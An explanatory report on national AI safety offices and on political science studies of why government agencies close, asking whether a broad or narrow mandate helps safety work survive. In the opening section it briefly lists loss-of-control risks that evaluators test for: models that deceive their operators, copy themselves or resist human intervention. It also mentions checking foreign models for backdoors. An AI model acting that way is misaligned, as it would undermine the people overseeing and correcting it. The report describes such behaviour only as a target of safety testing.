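# National AI safety offices: how the breadth of their mandate affects whether their safety work survives

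## What national AI safety offices do and what it means for one to last

A national AI safety office is a public body that studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence for a government. The United Kingdom and the United States each set one up in 2023. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, India and Australia followed, and the European Union runs an office that does much of the same work. Most began as an "AI Safety Institute", though some have since changed their name. They are young, and a change of government can quickly affect them. How well their safety work lasts may depend on what other tasks they and the bodies above them have.

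### The work

The best-known work of these offices is evaluation, which means structured testing of what an AI model can do and how it behaves. A test might check whether a model would help an untrained person make a chemical weapon, or whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to break them. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government paper that launched the British office, lists four early priorities for such tests: abilities that attackers could misuse, effects on society such as manipulation and bias, the security of the systems themselves, and loss of control, meaning models that deceive their operators, copy themselves or resist human intervention. The office, now called the AI Security Institute, tests leading models both before and after companies release them. Ministers ruled out from the start that it would declare any system "safe" or take responsibility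 for a decision to release one.

The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until it was renamed in 2026; "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines systems from rival countries for backdoors, hidden ways for an outsider to get in or take control.

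The Singapore AI Safety Institute specializes in testing in several languages, because some failures only appear outside English. With the Korean institute, it has also checked whether AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision) leak data during routine work.

Canada puts more weight on research. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the responsible minister, officials described two streams. One pays outside experts through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. The other consists of projects that the government itself directs, run with the National Research Council, on matters such as deepfake detection and the risks of autonomous agents. (The Canadian institute, confusingly, also goes by CAISI.)

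Much of the Japanese output is guidance. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) has published guides on red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points), evaluation, data quality and responding to AI incidents. Under the plan in IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), India's institute works through universities, companies and other partners that join a central hub and take up projects on its behalf.

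Safety offices also advise the rest of government. Australia's AI Safety Institute has the job of giving regulators technical information so that they can keep existing laws on privacy, consumer protection and online safety working as AI changes. In Britain, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser.

All of these governments except India's, along with those of France and Kenya, belong to an international network whose members run joint tests. The network has itself dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

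### What the offices cannot do

Most of these offices cannot order a company to do anything. The UK government stated in 2023 that its institute "is not a regulator". The head of the South Korean institute used almost the same words in an interview published as The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. Transformer's analysis *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies is legally required to listen to the US office. Testing before release therefore depends on the developer's consent, and a government can let the work fade without breaking any law.

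The EU is the exception. Under the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), the AI Office's tasks include investigating possible breaches of the rules on general-purpose AI models, which can be put to many different uses. The office collects complaints, runs evaluations and helps prepare decisions, but the Commission makes them.

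### Statute or executive decision

A legislature can create an office by passing a statute, or a president, a minister or a body like the European Commission can set one up with the authority and money they already have. The second kind of office is easier to change, because a minister can replace an earlier minister's decision, while undoing a statute takes another vote in the legislature.

Most of the AI offices depend on executive decisions. The clearest example is the US office, which the Biden administration created in 2023. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the next administration renamed it and shifted its focus. The U.S. Department of Commerce made the change through an announcement, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, and did not need a vote in Congress. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to write the office into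 law, said at a hearing that it is unhealthy for every administration to start a brand-new agency.

Ayres and Charlton announced Australia's institute in a ministerial media release, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, and Information Age reported that it would open in 2026. Singapore's media and technology agency, IMDA, gave the title of AI safety institute to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University, according to the university's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024).

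South Korea planned its AI safety institute before it had an AI law, and later wrote the institute into one. *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*, in The Asia Business Daily, reported the government's plan to open the institute in November 2024. The law came in January 2025 and took effect a year later, as CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), shows. The amended text from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) has an article on the institute, and the OECD describes the act as the institute's legal basis.

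The European Commission set up the EU's AI Office by its own decision before the AI Act, and the Act then referred back to that decision. Under the definition that accompanies the EU AI Act's *Article 64*, "AI Office" means a function of the Commission, and every reference to the Office counts as a reference to the Commission. The Act therefore fixes the tasks but seems to leave the Commission free to decide which of its departments carries them out.

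| Office | Began | Host | Legal basis | Main tasks | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: CAISSI (at first the AI Safety Institute) | 2023 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Executive decision | Voluntary testing agreements, security evaluations, standards, assessing foreign AI, opposing foreign regulation | NIST; MeriTalk |
| United Kingdom: AI Security Institute (at first the AI Safety Institute) | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Executive decision | Testing, research, sharing information | UK government; AI Security Institute |
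| European Union: AI Office | February 2024 | The Commission's department for digital policy | Commission decision; tasks also in the AI Act | Evaluating models, investigating breaches, guidance, promoting AI uptake | European Commission; EU AI Act |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | IPA, an agency under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency | Government decision; named in the 2024 innovation strategy | Evaluation methods, guidance, coordination, international work | Japan AI Safety Institute |
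| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, with IMDA | Designation by IMDA | Testing, studies of social effects, partnerships | Singapore AI Safety Institute; Nanyang Technological University |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | ETRI, a research institute | Executive decision, then statute | Protecting people from AI risks, cooperation with industry | The Asia Business Daily; OECD |
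| Canada: AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Executive decision | Research, joint testing, guidance | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
| India: AI Safety Institute | Announced January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics and IT ministry | Executive decision | Research and tools through partner institutions | IndiaAI |
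| Australia: AI Safety Institute | 2026 (announced November 2025) | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Executive decision | Testing, advice to regulators, international work | Australia's AI Safety Institute; Information Age |

### Breadth at three levels

A mandate is the set of tasks and powers that a law, an executive order or a minister's decision gives a public body. A single-purpose office has one main task, in this case assessing and reducing risks from AI. A multi-purpose agency does safety work alongside other tasks, such as promoting an industry, writing standards or enforcing rules.

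That sounds like a simple sorting exercise, but most of the offices sit inside something larger, which sits inside something larger again. Breadth exists at the level of the unit, at the level of its host, and at the level of the ministry on top, and the levels need not match. The British institute is a narrow unit in a department that covers the whole of science, innovation and technology. Australia has a similar pattern, and has kept the unit narrow by leaving practical guidance for industry to a separate body, the National AI Centre. (In both countries the host and the ministry are the same department.)

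The American office has a broad mandate, as do the agency and department above it. Its tasks range from evaluating dangerous capabilities to guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Its host agency, NIST, also does wider work on standards and voluntary guidelines. NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, whose mission is economic growth. Transformer noted that this mission could sometimes conflict with prioritizing safety. For that reason, some members of Congress have discussed moving the office to the Department of Energy, State or War.

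One short legal text gives the EU's AI Office the job of investigating companies and also requires it to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI. Japan's institute is also hard to classify, but for a different reason. Twelve ministries and agencies take part in it, from defence to agriculture, so there is no single ministry whose breadth one could measure.

One crude measure of breadth is the number of tasks in an office's official documents that have some aim other than reducing risk. The British founding paper lists three core functions, all of which concern risk. CAISI's list has six tasks, at least two of which are partly or wholly about international competition: assessing the state of the race with other countries, and securing American dominance in technical standards. Other people might count differently, because the line between safety and national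 security is unclear. The count also covers only what officials wrote down, which can differ from what staff do. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer in mid-2026 that, despite its new name and mission, the office was still testing and studying frontier models (the most capable ones) as it had under the previous administration.

Claims that a broad mandate protects safety work, or crowds it out, are hard to assess without knowing whether the broad mandate belongs to the unit doing the work or to the ministry that houses it. Staff in a narrow unit within a broad ministry might be clear about their job and still lose their funding to another part of the ministry.

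### Survival of the office, survival of the work

An office survives if it continues as a distinct organisation. The safety function is the work of testing models, researching risks, and publishing the findings or passing them on, whichever body does it. Either can survive without the other, so there are four possible combinations.

- The office and the work both survive. Britain's institute changed its name and still tests models, funds research and briefs ministers.
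- The office survives and the work withers. The US office is the nearest case: in November 2026 it was open but had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).
- The office ends and the work carries on. The UK's Frontier AI Taskforce no longer exists under that name, and the institute that followed it took over its work.
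- The office and the work both end. None of the nine offices has gone this way. It would happen in Canada, for instance, if the institute's initial five years of funding ran out and no other body continued the research.

Real cases fall between these. Whether an organisation exists is nearly a yes-or-no question, but a function can shrink by a little or a lot. Evidence from mid-2026 suggests that CAISI had not stopped working altogether, and NIST's page on the office still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that June. But an evaluation that only a few officials see is less useful to everyone else than a published one, and outsiders have a much harder time confirming that it took place.

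### Four threats

The most visible threat is closure, when a government or legislature ends the organisation. A budget cut leaves the organisation in place but reduces what it can do, and the safety work may lose more or less than its proportional share. Reorganisation includes moves to a new host, mergers, and changes of name or task. It can be harmless or even helpful, and the American lawmakers who have discussed taking CAISI out of NIST mostly want to strengthen CAISI.

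Hollowing out is the hardest to see from outside, because the office stays open while its safety function loses staff, money, leadership, independence or the right to publish. The loss has no single date and doesn't show on the organisation chart. Independence is in question in the United States, where two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could now alter or mute CAISI's findings, though others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

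The threats overlap, and people can classify the same event in different ways. For example, in 2023 the UK government presented its new institute as the "next step" after the Frontier AI Taskforce, which suggests that one body replaced another. But the institute, now the AI Security Institute, says in describing its mission that it was originally called the "Frontier AI Taskforce". A researcher would record a closure if they counted names, but not if they followed the work.

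## How often agencies are closed and what raises the risk

Political scientists have counted agency closures since the 1970s, and their counts are the best evidence on how often governments close agencies and what makes closure more likely. Most of the counts cover the United States and Britain, the most recent data end in 2014, and nobody collected them to study AI offices.

### Counting closures

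Herbert Kaufman made the first well-known count of agency closures in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). Of the 421 agencies he examined in the executive departments of the US government, only 27 (6%) had ended. This seemed to confirm an old belief that agencies, once created, are permanent.

But Kaufman's way of choosing agencies favoured survivors, as he admitted. Lewis (2002) explains in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that Kaufman sampled only agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so he missed any that opened and closed in between. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) add in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* that many of his agencies carried out core functions of the state, which governments rarely give up. They also give a fairer version of his result, that about 15% of the agencies that existed in 1923 were gone by 1973.

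Lewis built a list without this flaw. He took every agency created between 1946 and 1997 that he could find in the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory, apart from some types he left out on purpose. There were 426, and 251 of them had ended before the last day of 1997. (His paper gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%.)

The result depends on what counts as an ending. Lewis started with the manual's appendix of terminated agencies and removed those that had only changed their name or moved whole into a larger agency. The remaining agencies had either disappeared along with all their functions or changed their name, location and functions together. An agency in the second group loses its identity, but its staff and some of its work carry on.

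In 1995, a new Republican majority in Congress tried to close three science agencies in the Department of the Interior. It closed the Bureau of Mines, eliminating its staff and most of its functions. It also ended the National Biological Service as a separate agency, but most of the Service's people and work moved to the third agency, the US Geological Survey, which survived.

Lewis says that a closed agency's functions are usually transferred. So the 59% closure rate for agencies must be a good deal higher than the rate at which their work ends, though nobody in this line of research has measured the difference.

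Researchers disagree about when a reorganized agency counts as a new one. In 1949 the US National Archives moved into a larger agency and got a new name and some new duties. Lewis counts the result as a new agency. In *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?*, Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues treat it as the old one because it kept its leader, building and staff. They think Lewis's rule makes agencies look more short-lived than they are.

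### The hazard rate and the Cox model

A figure like 59% combines agencies that had fifty years to fail with agencies that had only one. Researchers therefore prefer the hazard rate, which is the chance that an agency ends in a given period if it has survived until then. Lewis's main analysis covers 251 endings over 6,477 agency-years (an agency-year is one agency observed for one year), an average hazard of about 3.9% a year. Agencies still open in 1997 count for the years they had existed, so the analysis needs no assumption about when they will close.

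To find out what moves the hazard up or down, Lewis used a Cox model, a standard tool that medical researchers also use to study how long patients live. The model has the form

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the hazard for an agency of age t, and h₀(t) is a baseline hazard that all agencies share. Each x describes the agency or its surroundings. Most are either 1 or 0, such as 1 if Congress created the agency by statute and 0 if not. Each b is a coefficient estimated from the data.

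When a switch goes from 0 to 1, the hazard is multiplied by exp(b), where b is the switch's coefficient. A coefficient of 0 has no effect, because exp(0) = 1. A coefficient of 0.69 doubles the hazard, and −0.69 halves it. When several switches are on, the hazard is multiplied by the exponential of the sum of their coefficients, which is the same as multiplying their separate effects.

The model is useful because it doesn't assume anything about how the baseline risk changes with age, but it gives only relative risks. A factor that triples the risk could raise it from 1% to 3% or from 10% to 30%, and you can't tell from the coefficients which applies to a particular agency.

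### Political turnover

These are the main coefficients from the first version of Lewis's model. "Unfriendly" means only that a different party is in control than when the agency began.

| Condition | Coefficient | Hazard multiplied by | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly president | 0.52 | 1.7 | Yes |
| Unfriendly majority in the House | 0.26 | 1.3 | Weakly |
| Unified government (president and Congress of one party) | 0.67 | 2.0 | Yes |
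| Republican president | 0.38 | 1.5 | Yes |
| New administration | 0.22 | 1.2 | Weakly |
| War | 0.96 | 2.6 | Yes |
| Temporary agency | 1.30 | 3.7 | Yes |
| Creation by statute | −0.73 | 0.48 | Yes |
| Own line in the budget | −0.14 | 0.87 | No |

"Yes" means significant at the 5% level and "weakly" at the 10% level, in one-tailed tests, which are the more lenient kind.

Lewis argues that agencies never escape the politics that created them. The people who failed to block an agency's creation try to close it when they gain power. One of his examples is the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, which produced research and forecasts. Its predictions of cotton prices had annoyed members of Congress, and a powerful farmers' lobby had always opposed it. When Eisenhower became president, his agriculture secretary abolished it and gave its functions to two other agencies.

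Unified government raises the risk of closure because closing an agency often takes the agreement of both Congress and the president. When different parties control Congress and the presidency, an agency is more likely to have a defender in one or the other.

The budget line, a rough stand-in for an agency's size, made no clear difference to the risk of closure. Neither did the actual starting budget when Lewis used that instead. This is a little surprising, since people usually assume that big agencies are harder to close.

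Lewis also ran a second version with an extra term for a complete swing, in which the president and the House majority are both unfriendly and government is unified. He estimates that such a swing raises the hazard by a total of 236%. He seems to have added the separate percentage increases, although effects in a Cox model multiply. The coefficients in that version sum to 1.58 (−0.14 + 0.41 + 0.56 + 0.75), which implies a hazard nearly five times as high.

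### A worked example

A Democratic administration set up the US AI office by executive action in 2023, while Republicans held the House. The same parties still held the presidency and the House in 2024, so in both years each was held by its founding party in Lewis's sense. Because government was also divided, all three political indicators were 0, and those two years can serve as the baseline.

In 2025 and 2026 the president is a Republican, so the unfriendly-president term applies. The House is still Republican, as it was in 2023, so the House term does not apply. Government is also unified, so the relative hazard is exp(0.52 + 0.67) = exp(1.19), or about 3.3.

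The Congress that sits from January 2027 has a Democratic House. Government is divided again, but the House majority differs from that of 2023 and so counts as unfriendly. The relative hazard is exp(0.52 + 0.26) = exp(0.78), or about 2.2.

If Congress had created the office by statute, both numbers would be multiplied by 0.48, which would lower the 3.3 to 1.6 and the 2.2 to about 1.05, almost back to the starting point. For example, if an office without a statute had a 2% chance of closure in 2024, its chance in 2025 would be roughly 6.6%. With a statute, the chance would be about 1% in 2024 and a little over 3% in 2025.

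The example is only an illustration, and small changes in method change the numbers a lot. Lewis's second version of the model gives 2.6 and 1.3 instead of 3.3 and 2.2. Adding his coefficient for Republican presidents raises the original pair to 4.8 and 3.2. The model also counts a Democratic House majority as "unfriendly" to an office that Democrats founded, only because Republicans held the House the year it was founded. Without counting that switch in House control, the figure for 2027 is 1.7.

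Lewis's data cover 1946 to 1997. Until 1983 presidents could end even statutory agencies through a reorganization plan, so a statute may protect an agency better now than it did on average in that period. Lewis left out purely advisory bodies, research and educational institutions, and offices too small to appear in the manual, and the US AI office might well have been excluded on more than one of these grounds. He also didn't count a simple change of name as an ending, so the office's two renamings would not by themselves have counted as one.

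### Agencies designed to resist presidents

Some agencies have features that limit a president's control over them, which political scientists call insulation. Lewis's *Adverse Consequences of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004) tested whether such agencies last longer, using 416 agencies from nearly the same data. It examined five features: creation by statute, exemption from the president's power to reorganize, a budget that skips the usual White House review, fixed terms for leaders, and rules requiring party balance among them.

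All five went with longer lives. Agencies that bypassed the budget review had close to a 60% chance of lasting fifty years, against 20% for the others. For fixed terms the difference was smaller, 35% against 25%, and statistically weaker. A statute added 20 to 30 percentage points to the chance of lasting fifty years. (The huge estimate for agencies outside the president's reorganization power deserves some suspicion, because only one of them ever ended, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare.)

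With other features held constant, agencies under a single head were about three times as likely to last fifty years as those under a board or commission. Lewis suggests that commissions are easy targets because they have a reputation for being slow and inefficient. Fixed terms and party balance protected some of them.

This model checks the earlier results using different controls from the 2002 one. A new party in the White House still raised the hazard of closure by 65%, but the effect of a Republican president disappeared.

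The 2004 results show that insulated agencies last longer, but they don't settle how much of this is due to the insulation. Congress chooses which agencies get fixed terms and budget exemptions, and it may choose ones that would have lasted anyway because farmers, banks or veterans care about them. Lewis controlled for whether government was divided when the agency began, and for whether the agency regulated, judged disputes or sold services. But he says the ideal measure would have been the strength of support from the people an agency serves, and he had no data on that.

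### Age and money

Anthony Downs, an economist who wrote a classic 1967 book on bureaucracy, thought that agencies are most likely to be closed when they are new and become safer every year as they gain allies. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis 2004) argues instead that politicians don't know how well a new agency will perform and learn about it only from rare events such as scandals and disasters. Because closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, they have reason to wait until they have seen enough bad news. If this is right, the risk of closure starts low, rises as politicians find out which agencies are bad, and falls once the worst ones have been closed.

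They tested the idea on 398 of Lewis's agencies, excluding temporary ones, of which 227 had ended. The hazard did rise and then fall, but the date of the peak is uncertain. Their abstract gives five years and their conclusion gives twelve, and in one of their models a peak at two years is indistinguishable from a peak at five. The evidence for the early rise is also weak, since the difference between the first and fifth years in that model barely reaches the 10% significance level. The evidence for the later decline is stronger.

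Kuipers and colleagues found something similar in a separate set of 142 independent US agencies, which they followed from 1935 to 2011. The main danger in their data was crowding. Once there were more than 64 independent agencies, each additional one made the others more likely to be closed. The effect was concentrated in agencies between about three and nine years old, particularly after the president who had created them left office. The oldest AI offices turned three in 2026, so if they follow the same pattern, most of their high-risk years are still ahead.

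Carpenter and Lewis also found, counterintuitively, that closures were rarer when the federal deficit was high. A budget balance about $100 billion better, in 1995 dollars, was associated with a roughly 50% higher risk of closure at any given time.

Their explanation is that closing an agency costs money at first. The government has to pay off or relocate staff, compensate the agency's clients and buy the consent of its supporters in Congress, while most of the programmes continue elsewhere. When Republicans wanted to abolish the Department of Energy in the 1990s, its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, cited an estimate that an earlier plan to do so would have saved $3.5 million, by eliminating her own office and staff.

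A rival explanation is that governments with money to spend may create large new agencies that absorb small ones, as the Drug Enforcement Administration replaced four earlier bodies. When Carpenter and Lewis added the number of new agencies to their models, the deficit effect shrank in all of them and was no longer significant in the Cox model. The safest conclusion is probably that hard times did not make closures more common in the United States.

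### Design effects that change with age

One study directly challenges the idea that good design makes an agency last. Boin and colleagues studied the 63 federal bodies created during Franklin Roosevelt's first term, from 1933 to 1936. All of them began under the same president, in the same economic crisis and with a friendly Congress, so political differences at their creation should matter less than in Lewis's data. More than half had ended within twelve years, and sixteen still existed in 2007.

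The effects of some design features reversed as a body aged. Bodies with a board or commission were more likely than others to end before about six and a half years, and less likely after that. Bodies independent of any larger agency followed the same pattern, with the change at about five and a half years. Neither creation by law nor a sunset clause, which ends a body on a set date unless the legislature renews it, made a significant difference once other factors were in the model.

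Of the New Deal bodies that ended, 83% did so under a Democratic president and a Democratic Congress, so political opponents did not close most of them either. But this figure may partly reflect timing, because Democrats held the presidency and Congress throughout these bodies' first decade, when most bodies fail. The lack of a statute effect among the New Deal bodies is also weaker evidence than the clear effect Lewis found, because it rests on only 47 endings rather than 251.

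Kuipers and colleagues, in their larger set of agencies, did find that a sunset clause raised the risk of closure. Agencies with budgets in the bottom quarter were the most vulnerable. They found no effect of creation by law, but all their agencies were independent of the cabinet departments, so the ones without a statute already had some distance from the president.

### Evidence from parliamentary systems

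A British prime minister with a majority can close almost any agency, because no separately elected president can block the decision and the second chamber is weak. One would therefore expect a change of government to threaten agencies even more in Britain than in the United States.

Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, studied 723 British public bodies that work at arm's length from ministers. Between 1985 and 2008, 420 of them ended, or about 7% a year. That is nearly twice the American rate, but the two rates are not comparable because they counted every merger, split and replacement as an ending.

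The distance on a left-right scale between the government that founded a body and the government of the day had no effect on the risk of closure. The estimated hazard ratio was 1.00, and it was fairly precise, with a margin of error from about 0.89 to 1.12 for a typical difference in distance. The current government's own position did matter. When public debt was at ordinary levels, right-wing governments closed more bodies of all kinds, whoever had founded them.

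Debt had a less consistent effect than in the American data. It raised the risk of closure for agencies between their third and seventh years and lowered it for younger and older ones. Left-wing governments reacted more strongly to debt.

James, Petrovsky and colleagues (2016), in *The Politics of Agency Death*, reached a different conclusion about turnover. They followed UK executive agencies, which deliver services under a minister's direction, from 1989 to 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially when the agency was getting heavy media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than those that met them, and the replacements did no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that relied less on the government's budget were somewhat less likely to close.

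Both results could be true. Greasley and Hanretty compared the ideology of whole governments, while James and colleagues also looked at changes of minister. A new minister with the same party and views may still want to be seen doing something new. The two teams also studied different kinds of public body, and executive agencies are closer to ministers. The AI Security Institute is a unit inside a department, so it doesn't fit neatly into either group.

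Closure may also be the wrong thing to measure. Bertelli and Sinclair (2016) studied a mass reorganization of British public bodies and looked separately at whether each body should stay independent, how it should be organized, and what should happen to its functions. They report that the usual focus on survival hid all the influence of political disagreement between the parties and the agencies. If that holds more widely, the zero in Greasley and Hanretty's data may mean that governments deal with bodies they dislike in ways other than closing them.

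*Mass administrative reorganization, media attention, and the paradox of information* (2015), by the same researchers, examines how newspaper coverage affected closures when the coalition government reorganized these bodies. A body was less likely to close if it featured prominently in the papers that the government's core supporters read. Prominence in the papers read by the junior coalition partner's supporters made no such difference. Coverage seems to protect an agency when the government's core supporters see it, which may be why James and colleagues found that media attention endangered agencies that a new minister had inherited.

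Insulating an agency may even prompt later governments to reorganize it. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, which traces all agencies in Sweden's executive administration between 1960 and 2014, argues that governments often reorganize to undo the protections their predecessors built in.

### What the studies can say about breadth

None of these researchers recorded how broad an agency's mandate was. Lewis had data on how an agency was created, who ran it and who reviewed its budget. In 2004 he also had data on a few types of activity, but he did not count tasks. Boin and colleagues sorted each body by its type of policy, such as regulation or redistribution.

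Greasley and Hanretty came closer to the subject but in a way that hides breadth. They gave each body one main purpose: regulation, fair decision-making, expertise, or representing groups such as consumers. A body with several purposes went under whichever they considered the most encompassing, so a regulator that also gave expert advice counted simply as a regulator. (The two of them agreed on 76% of the bodies before they discussed the rest.)

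Their results on agencies' purpose are still useful. Regulators faced half the hazard of closure that representative bodies did. Expert bodies, which are the most like an AI safety office, faced about three quarters of it, though that estimate was only weakly significant. In the 2004 American analysis, too, regulators had less than half the hazard of agencies that did not regulate. The kind of task an agency has therefore seems to affect its survival. If a mandate that includes enforcement lasts longer, the reason may be the kind of task it includes rather than the number of tasks.

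Kuipers and colleagues come closest to measuring breadth. For every year of each agency's life, they counted how many purposes had been added to its official mission and how many had been removed. Neither number had a significant effect on the agency's chance of ending. But because they measured changes, an agency that always had ten purposes would look the same as one that always had a single purpose. And with only 74 endings in the data, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. The result is weak evidence that adding tasks doesn't greatly change an agency's chance of survival, and almost no evidence about whether broad agencies outlast narrow ones.

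Individual cases suggest that a broad remit can either endanger an agency or help its work survive. The Office of Technology Assessment advised the US Congress on science and technology. According to Carpenter and Lewis, many Republicans resented its expansion into areas such as health care, and the office closed in 1995 when the party took control of Congress. In Britain, the narrowly focused Apple and Pear Research Council closed in 2003, after its industry shrank and a review criticized its performance. The government gave its work to the broader Horticultural Development Council and widened that body's remit to include apples and pears.

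The British data record the apple council only as a termination. All the statistics have this limit because they track organizations rather than their work. Carpenter and Lewis knew that governments can leave an agency "effectively dead" by cutting its budget. They excluded such cases because they considered them rare and often followed soon by formal closure. That may be true of the large agencies in their data, but nobody has shown it for small technical units.

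The research is also hard to apply to small offices, because most of it covers only agencies big enough to be listed in an official directory. For the American AI office, that would be its host, NIST. If the office closed and NIST continued, a dataset like Lewis's might not record the closure.

Kuipers and colleagues reexamined the administrations in Lewis's data that were independent of the cabinet departments. Among these, 43 of the 51 that were components of a larger agency had ended, compared with 10 of the 25 that stood on their own. The comparison does not account for age, size or legal basis, and the components may have been smaller or newer. Still, the gap is wide, and it gives a hint about national AI safety offices, because almost all of them are components of a larger organization.

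## How mandate breadth affects who defends an agency and who attacks it

Without direct measurements of breadth, the case for or against a broad mandate rests mainly on arguments about politics. An agency's old opponents may be waiting for a chance to close it, but Lewis points out that the coalition that created it also stays active, promoting it and seeking more money for it. People disagree about whether extra tasks add more supporters than opponents.

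### The argument for a broad mandate

The natural supporters of an agency that only inspects bridges would be the engineers who work with it and people who worry about bridges. If the legislature then asked it to publish traffic statistics and fund university research, freight companies would come to rely on the statistics and universities on the grants. Each group would then have something to lose if the agency closed, and each would have its own allies in the legislature, often on different committees.

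A broader mandate also makes an agency more work to close. Someone has to decide whether to end each task or move it to another agency, and each decision gives a different group a reason to object. Lewis thinks agencies created by statute last longer partly because they can win support on both the committees that authorize programmes and those that fund them. If so, an agency whose tasks fall under several authorizing committees might last even longer.

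A broad mandate may not protect the whole agency, because people defend the task they use. If an agency inspects bridges and also publishes statistics for freight companies, those companies have little reason to fight for the bridge inspectors once they hear that another department will publish the same statistics. New tasks can also give an agency new opponents.

### The argument for a narrow mandate

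It is easy to explain what an agency with one job does and to see what is lost if it closes. If a government closes its only investigator of chemical accidents and a plant blows up a year later, voters know which decision to blame. A narrow agency also does fewer things that could annoy anyone.

But few people have a strong reason to fight for it. Safety work mostly benefits people who never learn that it helped them, such as the worker who would have died in an explosion that didn't happen. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups whose members each gain a lot are better at organizing than large groups whose members each gain a little. The public's interest in safety is usually spread thinly across a large group.

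Lewis expected small agencies that serve one specific interest to be easier to close. His expectation combined breadth with size, but he measured only size, which made no clear difference. *Bureaucratic Deaths*, the Wilson Quarterly's summary of his paper for general readers, nevertheless reported that smaller agencies were more likely to disappear.

AI safety offices also struggle to find reliable supporters. The people who would gain most from their work are the victims of accidents that may never happen. AI companies are the most obvious organized group that could defend the offices, but a company can value government testing one year and resent it the next.

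### Specialists and generalists

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman described this trade-off more generally in 1977. Their field, organizational ecology, studies populations of organizations much as biologists study species. An organization's niche is the range of conditions in which it can survive. A specialist does very well in a narrow niche. A generalist can survive in more conditions but has to keep spare capacity, such as staff it doesn't need most of the time.

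In stable conditions, specialists should outcompete generalists because they don't maintain spare capacity for other conditions. When conditions change, the result depends on how much the conditions differ and how long each set lasts. If two sets of conditions demand similar things, a generalist gives up little by preparing for both.

If good and bad conditions demand very different things, the length of each spell matters. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a specialist earns 10 a year in good conditions and nothing in bad ones, while a generalist earns 6 a year in both. The specialist earns more on average if conditions are good more than 60% of the time. Suppose also that neither can last more than a year without income. The specialist can then survive a bad spell of six months but not one of three years, however high its long-run average would have been.

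Freeman and Hannan tested the theory in 1983 on restaurants in 18 California cities. Specialist restaurants coped well with short swings in trade, while generalists did better when the swings were large and long.

This theory only partly fits public bodies. A party often holds the White House for four or eight years, a long time for a young agency, so the theory seems to favour generalists. But a legislature can close a healthy agency in the first months of a hostile period, whereas a restaurant usually fails when its money runs out. An agency also often needs a new law or order to change its tasks, while a restaurant can change its menu itself.

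A wide range of political support protects an agency, but a long list of tasks doesn't guarantee that support. The biggest difference between an agency and a restaurant is who pays. A restaurant with a varied menu can draw varied customers, who all bring money, but a US agency with ten tasks may still get its whole budget through one subcommittee of Congress.

### Three narrow agencies

We can compare the two arguments with the records of four American agencies. Three did mainly one kind of work, and the fourth, the Bureau of Mines, did many. The staff and budget figures are approximate, and those for the closed agencies are from shortly before they closed.

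| Agency | Work | Most direct beneficiaries | Staff | Yearly budget | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Studies of science and technology for Congress | Congressional committees | 140 permanent | $22 million | Closed in 1995 |
| Chemical Safety Board | Investigating chemical accidents | Plant workers and neighbours | Under 50 | $14 million | Open, but the White House wants to close it |
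| National Transportation Safety Board | Investigating transport accidents | Travellers and transport companies | 400 | $140 million | At work since 1967 |
| Bureau of Mines | Research on safety, pollution and materials; mineral statistics; helium | The mining industry and miners | 1,800 | $155 million | Closed in 1995–96 |

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. The office worked mainly for committees and its studies often took more than a year, so many members of Congress had never asked it for anything. When Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and wanted to show they would cut Congress's own budget first, few members would miss the office. The Congressional Research Service, which answers questions for every member, survived the cuts.

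The Office of Technology Assessment did one type of work for one client, Congress, but its subjects ranged widely, and that breadth was part of what Republicans resented. It therefore seems only partly an example of a narrow agency with too small a constituency. Some of its work resumed inside a broader body in 2002, when Congress's audit office began doing technology assessments.

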